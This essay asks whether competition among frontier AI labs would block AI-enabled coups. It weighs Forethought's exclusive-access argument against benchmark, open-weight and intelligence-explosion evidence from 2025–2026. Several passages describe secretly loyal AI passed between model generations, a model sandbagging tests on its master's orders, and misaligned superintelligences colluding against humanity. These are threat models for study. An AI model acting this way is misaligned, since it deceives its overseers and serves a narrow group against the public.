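# Does competition between AI developers prevent AI-enabled coups?

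## The exclusive-access argument and the objection from competition

A coup is an illegal seizure of power over a country by a small group. In a military coup, officers use troops to displace the government. In an executive coup, a head of state who came to office lawfully removes the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. More than 200 coups by force or the threat of force succeeded between 1950 and 2010, mostly outside mature democracies. Part of the reason for this pattern is that a coup needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to take part, officials have to carry out orders, and the rest of the army has to stand aside. Where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, a plotter can hardly raise the idea of a coup with them.

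An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power over a country, by one person or a small group, that relies on advanced AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such coups could become possible even in established democracies. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford that studies the problems very capable AI will bring. It concerns AI well beyond what existed when it was published in April 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. The skills that help most with seizing power, such as these, are called coup-enabling capabilities.

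"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where AI openly obeys one leader or a small group above law and institution. A president whose robot soldiers followed every order, legal or not, would no longer need the consent of human soldiers. The second is secret loyalty, where AI appears to serve its users or institution but covertly serves someone else. A company's chief executive could have one generation of AI plant the loyalty in the next, until it reached the systems the army buys. The third is exclusive access, where a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else can. Singular and secret loyalty become most dangerous once governments and armies have deployed AI widely. Exclusive access is dangerous even without wide deployment, and it is the factor that competition between developers seems most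 likely to remedy.

### The argument in steps

A frontier lab is an organisation that develops AI at or near the best level in the world. (Forethought writes "AI project", which also covers government programmes.) Forethought makes its case in prose; numbered, it runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI will have coup-enabling capabilities.
2. If everyone had access to those capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check.
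3. The number of frontier labs will probably shrink, and one lab may pull far ahead of the rest.
4. The labs that remain will not share their strongest capabilities widely, or will share them late.
5. Inside those labs, access will narrow to a few people, most likely executives or senior government officials.
6. So a few people may end up with much stronger capabilities than everyone else, which makes a seizure of power far more likely.

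Premise 2 is a concession, and the objection from competition starts there. The weight of the argument falls on premises 3 to 5.

Cost is one reason to believe premise 3. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Frontier AI also has many features of a natural monopoly, since it is very expensive to develop but cheap to provide to each additional customer. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. Governments might reduce the number of leading developers further. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. If a state merged its labs to improve security or pool their chips, the merged project might gain a lead of many years.

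Accelerating progress could have the same effect. Once AI does the work of AI research, each improvement may speed up the next, leading to very fast progress known as an intelligence explosion. The same lead in months would then give a lab a larger lead in capability. Being three months ahead may matter little when progress is slow, but a great deal when it is fast. Forethought adds that a lab with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or even sabotaging them.

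Premise 4 depends largely on internal deployment, a lab's use of a model it has not released to the public. Labs were already using models internally for months before release. Forethought thinks this period could lengthen as worries about safety and security grow, and expects labs to withhold the most dangerous skills, such as advanced hacking and military research, from the public for a long time.

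Premise 5 concerns who has access to models inside the lab. In 2025 employees could use versions of a model with few safety guardrails. As models become more dangerous, labs will probably restrict even their own staff, but a chief executive could demand an exemption on grounds of productivity, or a head of state on grounds of national security. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and any of them might notice tampering and report it, but if AI replaces them, perhaps only the people at the top will still have access. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a leader who quietly diverted 1% of a lab's computing power to plotting would have the equivalent of a million very capable people working on it. Outsiders might not know what a lab's internal models could do. In April 2025 no rule required labs to disclose this, and a secretly loyal model could underperform in tests if its master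 told it to.

Premise 5 does not establish the conclusion, because wide access could prevent a coup even if narrow access were not enough to carry one out. To support the conclusion, Forethought describes how someone with exclusive access could hack the army's autonomous weapons, build a private force in automated factories, or use AI as a political strategist no opponent can match. Davidson has since sounded more cautious. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, he said it was "a lot less clear" that a head of state could succeed with exclusive access alone. He thought the obvious use of that access would be to work out how to get loyal AI into the army and other critical systems.

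### The objection

The strongest form of the objection is that premise 2 is true but takes little to satisfy. A check on a plotter requires only some independent actors whose AI is close enough in strength to notice the plot and make it likely to fail. Multipolar competition, in which several frontier labs have AI of similar strength, would supply these actors. Rival labs want customers, so they would sell to the army, the legislature, the courts and the press. A plotter at one lab would then face institutions advised by another lab's AI. Open-weight models make this check harder to remove, because their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can run and change the models, and no executive or president can recall the copies.

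Forethought agrees with a fair amount of this. In its case against a single centralised project, it notes that several projects of similar strength could deploy AI systems that monitor each other, and that a project without competitors would have less reason to share its best work. It also wants armies to buy AI from more than one developer. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he would welcome two independently developed superhuman AIs, because one could audit the other and there would be no particular reason to think someone had subverted both. On AXRP he granted that a company's coup becomes much more doubtful if a rival's AI controls half the military. So the dispute is about whether competition will last and how far its effects will reach.

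Davidson's interviewers put the objection to him directly. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, did so in an episode on the Forethought report. When someone worries that powerful AI will let people do a bad thing, he said, it is natural to ask why other people would not use powerful AI to stop them. He then offered two answers, and Davidson agreed. One is that under exclusive access, the others have worse AI. The other is that under singular loyalty, a president's control of the robots may arguably be legal, and those who resist may look like the ones staging the coup.

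Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised a version of the objection that does not require anyone to match the leader. Everyone else would have "follower models", perhaps a generation behind, and could ask them what threatened democracy and how to prevent it, so a plotter would face a better-advised society than today's. Davidson replied that the followers may be very far behind if labs release models six or twelve months late during a period of rapid self-improvement. He added that people often ignore the tools they have. For example, a politician whose AI warns of secret loyalties may not take the warning seriously. More competition between labs would do little about that second problem. Wiblin was testing the argument rather than rejecting it, and later in the interview he put the chance of such a seizure of power in the United States at "a fair bit higher than 1%".

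Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more general argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which does not discuss the Forethought report. He is responding to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with the sensors, lamps and filters that slow an engineered disease. He adds that the defence need not fully succeed, because a high chance that an attack will partly fail is a strong deterrent. He thinks defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody even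 somewhat keeps up. He therefore wants technology to spread and distrusts blanket hostility to open weights, though he calls his own arguments speculative.

Buterin's defence depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leader must not control all of them. The leader must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. The leader also must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to resist. The first condition seems doubtful for a coup inside one country, because a national army already answers to a single commander. A president would start out with control of armed force, which Buterin's rogue AI has to acquire.

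In another respect, Buterin's argument works better against human plotters than against rogue AI. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) discussed his essay on the forum LessWrong, where the researcher Abram Demski objected that even thousands of top AI companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably join forces against humanity. By contrast, Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if someone plants a secret loyalty in the first lab's AI, there is little reason to expect one in the second lab's AI, which would be more likely to refuse to collude and to help stop the plot.

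It is harder to say how close the second-strongest AI has to be. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was probably too big, and would be more hopeful with several US companies within three months of the frontier. Davidson replied in the same thread that six months "seems fine", because rolling out physical infrastructure and completing a takeover would take years. That is hard to reconcile with his warning to Wiblin about six-month release delays, unless a plot that needs factories and robots leaves much more time to respond than one that needs only software and good advice. It also matters a lot whether a small lead stays small. Buterin himself said in a separate interview with 80,000 Hours that steady exponential growth preserves the ratios of power between AIs, while faster growth widens them.

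### What "exclusive" means

The word covers three different situations, and the objection does not hit them equally hard.

Premise 3 is that a single lab stands far above all the others, which is false if multipolar competition keeps several labs level. But Forethought had already said that its analysis makes no strong assumption about the number of leading projects. It called the risk "significantly higher" with a sole frontier project and still serious with several similarly capable companies. Refuting premise 3 therefore removes the worst case but leaves a weaker version of the argument.

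In another case, a few labs are far ahead of everyone else. Here the objection targets premise 4, and the number of labs says little about whether that premise holds, because five labs can all hold back their best models. The labs might check one another, but a court or legislature could not check any of them without AI of comparable strength, which it would have to get from a lab willing to sell or from an open-weight model. The objection then depends on how far the AI available to outsiders lags behind what the labs use internally.

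Finally, a few people inside a lab may have access that their colleagues lack. Competition between labs doesn't refute premise 5, since five labs may mean five chief executives with private access to superhuman AI. The objection applies instead to the next step, because the other four labs can still match a chief executive who outclasses their own staff and the public. This works only if the other labs know what to look for, and Forethought worries that they may not if capabilities are hidden. The objection is weaker against a head of state, who could demand privileged access from every lab in the country at once.

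## What the AI industry of 2025 and 2026 shows about exclusive access

### The gap between the leading labs

In April 2025 Forethought expected the number of frontier labs to shrink and thought that one of them might pull far ahead. Twenty months later, neither has happened, as far as outsiders can tell. When Forethought wrote, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the only labs that had ever led the GPQA Diamond test, and they still hold the top three places. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, removed the test from its Intelligence Index in September 2026 because the best models scored too close to the maximum for differences to show.

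Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. In the autumn of 2026, first place changed hands twice in about three weeks. When version 5 of the index launched on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later Google took the lead with Gemini 4 Carbon, at 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By mid-November Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), so the best models of the first and third labs were only four points apart.

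Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found similar results with its own index. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported scores of 169 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch's cybersecurity version of the index matters more here because cyber offence is a coup-enabling capability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also tied on that version, at 171, though Epoch warns that some of its cyber scores come from only a few tests.

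The leading lab also varies from test to test. In November OpenAI led on scientific research tasks and on an early test of robotics, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on hard physics problems and factual knowledge.

These scores are good evidence that no lab has released a model far better than its rivals', but much weaker evidence about the models labs keep private. For more than seven months, Google released no proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class. Then, on 30 September, it gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 23 points more than its last model of that size, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google would have looked well behind in the mid-September rankings, although it had presumably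 almost finished a far better model. Similarly, two labs with equal public models may have very unequal private ones. The rankings also don't measure persuasion or political strategy, where a plotter might most want an advantage.

### Open-weight models and the chips to run them

If the labs keep their best models to themselves, everyone else may have to rely on open-weight ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured how far these trail by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each one's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Major open-weight models of earlier years had mostly come out two to six months behind, so the lag shows no clear trend. Raschka adds that the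 labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

On cyber offence the lag is longer, even among known models. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about a lead of six months.

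The size of the gap also depends on the tests. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the Intelligence Index and by 12 on version 5, where Artificial Analysis drew 60% of the score from tests with private questions or answers. Perhaps some open-weight developers had tuned their models to the public tests, or perhaps the new tests are harder in ways that favour the leaders. Even 12 points understated the gap, because that open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet published its weights. The best model that people could download scored 32, compared with the leader's 58, and ranked below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model.

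Scores like these can understate how useful a weaker model is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A legislature might be able to use such a model to check its software for tampering, but it would be much less likely to succeed if a model two generations newer had done the tampering.

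Publishing a model's weights also does nothing to equalise access to the chips needed to run it. Someone with more chips can run more copies at once and let each copy work longer on a problem. The extra working time alone makes a large difference. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, where each task cost about a tenth as much. An organisation that obtained the best model in the world but could afford only the lowest setting would have been only 3 points ahead of one running the best downloadable model at full effort.

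Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have far fewer chips than their American rivals. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated how much power the buildings could use by counting cooling units in satellite photographs, and used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. Their estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

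Chinese labs had partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China. The commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that in November 2026 the US government and the American labs moved to block these rentals, along with chip smuggling and the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. He expects the American lead, currently three to six months, to grow to about nine.

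As a side effect, US efforts to hold back Chinese labs will probably leave the free models available to American courts, newspapers and opposition parties further behind. These users could rent chips from American cloud companies, so they would not face the shortage that Chinese labs do. But they would depend on those companies, and a president planning to seize power could pressure a handful of cloud providers more easily than thousands of separate users.

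There is also a serious case against open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, including people planning an attack. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI with strong hacking skills lets a smaller group with less expertise disrupt important infrastructure, which makes some kinds of coup more plausible. Buterin, by contrast, fears a single actor getting far ahead of everyone else more than he fears the technology spreading. Which danger is greater depends on who is plotting the coup. A chief executive or president with access to a lab's best internal model gains almost nothing from an older public one, while their opponents may gain a good deal. For outsiders without access to a lab, an open-weight model could be the most powerful tool they ever get. Forethought's argument about exclusive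 access concerns insiders, and against them open weights seem to help more than they hurt, provided that open models stay close enough to the frontier.

### Who gets the strongest capabilities

Forethought also predicted that labs would keep their models' most dangerous skills from the public. An early case was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave privileged access to chosen partners, in a coalition called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* names Apple, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google and the bank JP Morgan Chase among them. Google, a direct competitor, therefore had access to the model. Still, Anthropic decided who got access, and the partners named are large companies rather than the courts, legislatures and newspapers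 that would have to resist a coup.

Anthropic's advantage in hacking did not last long. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, Claude Mythos Preview has 165 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, has 162. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sold to ordinary subscribers, scored above both. But customers may not get all the abilities that an index score measures. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI judged Astra to have reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and would at first give only trusted testers access to its most powerful cybersecurity skills. So a lab can sell a model to millions of people and still reserve one dangerous ability for a few. *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Google did something similar in October, when it offered Gemini 4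 Carbon first to selected cyber defenders.

The publicly known delays between first access and wider release are short. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it to the public on 13 October. OpenAI promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that subscribers would get access within days of the first organisations. Both delays are far shorter than the six or twelve months that worried Davidson, but they are measured from the day the first customers got the model. The labs' own staff may have been using it for much longer. That earlier period matters most to Forethought's argument, and there is the least public evidence about it.

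A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 gives a rare view of exclusive access (Anthropic, 2026). The labs said that while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages private and proves who sent them, so a plotter who could secretly break it might read opponents' plans or forge orders. The labs reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

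For critics of the exclusive-access argument, it matters that two competing labs separately reached the same kind of result within months of each other. If one lab had wanted to keep such a weakness for its own use, it could not have counted on the other to miss it or stay silent. This is how critics say competition should work, and it happened with models that no public ranking had covered.

The parity may be less complete than it sounds, though. Nothing in the statement shows that both labs found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, each knew of weaknesses that the other could not have exposed. Without the dates, outsiders also can't tell whether one lab was a week or several months ahead.

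What happened to everyone else supports Forethought's side of the argument. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published by Anthropic, had described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published the details. When the labs found weaknesses in cryptography that people do use, they withheld the details. This is reasonable, and security researchers often do the same until a repair is ready, but it means that access narrowed just when the knowledge became useful for an attack. The labs are also adding safeguards to stop their internal models from helping to develop such attacks, which fits Forethought's expectation that they would restrict their own staff. The statement leaves open who, if anyone, is exempt.

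People without access had trouble even judging how worried to be. On 2 December the National Security Agency, the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint notice the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how severe the problem was.

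Outsiders could still protect themselves by following the advice to move to the post-quantum standards, even without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. This supports Wiblin's suggestion that people with weaker AI can defend themselves if they get good warning. However, the warning came from the labs and the government, and a plotter in either place would have had strong reason to withhold it.

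The labs' exclusive hold on this knowledge also does not look permanent. The labs note that others besides American labs are doing such research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If open-weight models continue to trail by three to seven months, people outside the leading labs might be able to repeat the findings in 2027.

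The US government was in a different position from the start, because it learned of the weaknesses from both labs before the public did. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the administration's group on superintelligence. He said that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to national security, and he reminded the companies of commitments they had made in a "White House Accord". Nothing in the joint statement suggests that the labs gave officials their unreleased models. But a president who wanted to misuse the findings would not have needed either lab to be ahead of the other, because both had already reported to the same government.

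## Whether a small lead would grow during an intelligence explosion

### From months to capability

Forethought's main reply to the objection is a prediction that the leading labs, though they may be close together now, will not stay close. Once one lab's AI can do its researchers' work, that lab speeds up, while rivals a few months behind continue at the old pace until their own AI can do the same. The rivals are still only a few months behind in time, but the leader makes far more progress in those months than it would have at the old pace.

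Davidson told 80,000 Hours that whoever automates AI research first "gets a big speed boost". He said there might be "only really one game in town" for perhaps a year, even if several projects had looked evenly matched before. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes the same argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human AI researchers would quickly build AI vastly stronger than its competitors'. Society might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against the same AI. She stresses that this depends heavily on how fast AI improves after that point. She would rather make labs sell the models they use internally than rely on keeping the labs evenly matched.

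The boost could be large because a lab could run so many AI researchers at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives a workforce of 20 million, whereas frontier labs employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, and it assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than current models do.

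As an illustration, suppose that capability, on some measure, normally grows tenfold a year. A developer with a three-month lead is then 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times as capable as its rival. If the leader automates AI research *L* years before its rival and works at *s* times the normal speed throughout that lead, it will be 10^(*s* × *L*) times as capable when the rival automates too.

| Leader's speed | Length of lead | Leader's advantage |
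|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Twice normal | 3 months | 3.2 times |
| Ten times normal | 3 months | 316 times |
| Ten times normal | about 6 weeks | 18 times |

Doubling the speed makes little difference, but a tenfold speed-up changes the situation completely. The last row gives more support to critics of the exclusive-access argument. Halving the lead reduces the advantage to its square root, so close competition matters more during an intelligence explosion than before it.

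*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts GPT-4's effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) at 100,000 to a million times that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released about four years earlier. As a rough comparison, a factor of 316 is nearly half that gap, measured in tenfold increases.

The table ends when the rival automates. If the rival then follows the same path three months behind, the leader's advantage at any moment is the factor by which the leader has improved over the previous three months. Steady progress at ten times the old pace would keep that advantage at a factor of 316. Further acceleration would increase it, and a return to the old pace would eventually reduce it to 1.8 again.

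*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a general version of this point, which Buterin had also made informally. The paper applies it to economies, but the mathematics is the same for AI. Suppose one group's size at time *t* is e^(*t*^*n*), and another group follows the same curve with a head start of *c*, so its size is e^((*t* + *c*)^*n*). The ratio between them is e^((*t* + *c*)^*n* − *t*^*n*). If *n* = 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays at e^*c*. If *n* is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and the ratio rises, even though both groups follow the same curve. For *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the leader is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2.

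### Would progress keep accelerating?

Whether a lead widens or merely holds therefore depends on whether automated research would keep getting faster. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, use a standard model from the economics of innovation. Software quality, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

where *E* is the amount of research labour, *λ* measures how much extra labour helps, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, better software means more or better AI researchers, so the model makes *E* proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). It rises over time if *r*, defined as *λ*/*β*, is greater than 1, and falls if *r* is less than 1.

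Chan and colleagues take their value of *r* from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and counted the people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. At their average, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months than at the start.

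Applying the same equation to two labs three months apart gives a smaller gap than the table shows. The leader's software would be about 1.6 times as good as its rival's at the start and about 11 times as good after 17 months, with the gap still growing. The gap reaches a factor of 316 only if the tenfold boost arrives almost at once. If the boost builds up over a year and a half, a rival three months behind gets much of it too.

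These estimates are also very uncertain. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three 90% intervals include values of *r* below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The historical data come from years when labs were also adding computing power very quickly, so some of what looks like better software may be the effect of more chips, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting those would make *r* higher.

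*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter test for a self-sustaining explosion. Its model separates making AI more efficient from making it more capable and requires sufficient returns from both, so strong returns on one would not make up for weak returns on the other. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that growth can be faster than exponential on one measure of intelligence and not on another. A claim that the leader is pulling away should therefore specify the measure, ideally one that reflects what a plotter or a defender could do with the AI.

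### What would narrow or widen the gap

Computing power may be the most important limit. Researchers use chips to test their ideas, and millions of AI systems doing research would have to share the chips their lab already had. Work by Whitfill and Wu, cited by Chan and colleagues, suggests from limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms alone would not solve this problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs to the same degree. But if small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, computing power would limit progress much less. Researchers already make some predictions of this kind, but nobody yet knows how far the method extends.

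If the supply of chips limits AI progress, a lab gains less from being first to automate research and more from having the most chips. The second lab to automate research could then overtake the first if it had more chips.

Training time also limits how far a lead can grow. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, as long as the lead in the example. A leader that had to wait for a full training run would be about one generation ahead when its rival automated its own research. To get much further ahead, it would have to keep improving an existing model or find ways to train new ones faster. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Davidson, Houlden and two co-authors found in 2026 that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome this, but there is little evidence about which tasks will be hard to automate.

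Automation has also been gradual so far, whereas the example assumes it happens all at once. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in almost all their technical work. If each lab automates a little more every month, the leader never works ten times as fast as a rival that has not automated.

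Rivals can also catch up by learning what the leader did. Staff change employers, methods leak, and a lab can train its model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). An earlier acceleration seems to have spread quickly among developers. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced these models, but by late 2025 Anthropic was nearly level with it on Epoch's index.

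Some of these routes could close during an intelligence explosion. Rivals can't distil a model they can't access. If AI does most of the research, fewer people will understand the methods well enough to take them to another lab. Labs are already careful about what they reveal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of its progress and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

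Forethought lists more chips, lobbying, sabotage and a government merger of labs as ways to extend a lead, but some of these would probably be too slow. New data centres and chip factories take years to build, so a lab three months ahead would mostly have to rent or buy existing capacity. Hacking a rival could be much faster, and the leader's growing capability would directly help. A government could do more than any lab to widen a lead, by merging projects or restricting some of them. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to be able to slow automated research, warn that badly designed powers could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

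### What METR measured in November 2026

Measurements at Anthropic suggest that AI progress is already speeding up. Anthropic gave METR staff access to internal data for 11 weeks and let them interview about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

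The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could copy some of what it has learned.

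The second set of measurements comes from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analysed OpenAI's figures for the pretraining loss of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

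This does not mean that OpenAI's AI is improving seven times faster. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, and Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal. Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain why broader capability indices show no such bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports this as a hypothesis that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

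Another, more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI fixed a problem and then made use of computing power it had not been exploiting well. The pseudonymous gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the curve bends around March 2026, when a new model brought two years of research together. This explanation seems plausible. If it is right, the sevenfold figure is a poor guide to the future, and OpenAI was making up lost ground rather than extending a lead.

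So far, the acceleration has not opened a visible gap between the leading labs. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0 on its capability index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9. By October 2026, both companies had models at 169. If Anthropic had worked at twice its old pace for a year while OpenAI kept its old pace, Anthropic should have gained about a year's worth of progress on OpenAI. Instead, Anthropic's top score rose about 19 points, about two more than OpenAI's. Either OpenAI sped up by a similar amount or METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high.

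Public scores cannot rule out that a developer has a private lead, and the new loss data don't show whether one does. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Like OpenAI's, the curve falls over time. But labs split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their loss figures are hard to compare.

The labs' closeness is also a weak test of Forethought's prediction, because the prediction concerns a later stage. Chan and colleagues say that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that level. At twice the normal speed, the illustrative three-month lead grows only from 1.8 to 3.2, which could be hard to spot in public rankings.

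### From capability to power

A lab with far better AI than its rivals would still have to turn that advantage into control of a country. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulation causes delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields with slow or expensive experiments. The leading lab would therefore probably gain an advantage in hacking well before it gained one in new weapons. An advantage in persuasion and political strategy may come somewhere between the two, since AI can practise these skills in simulation but has to try them on people to learn whether they work.

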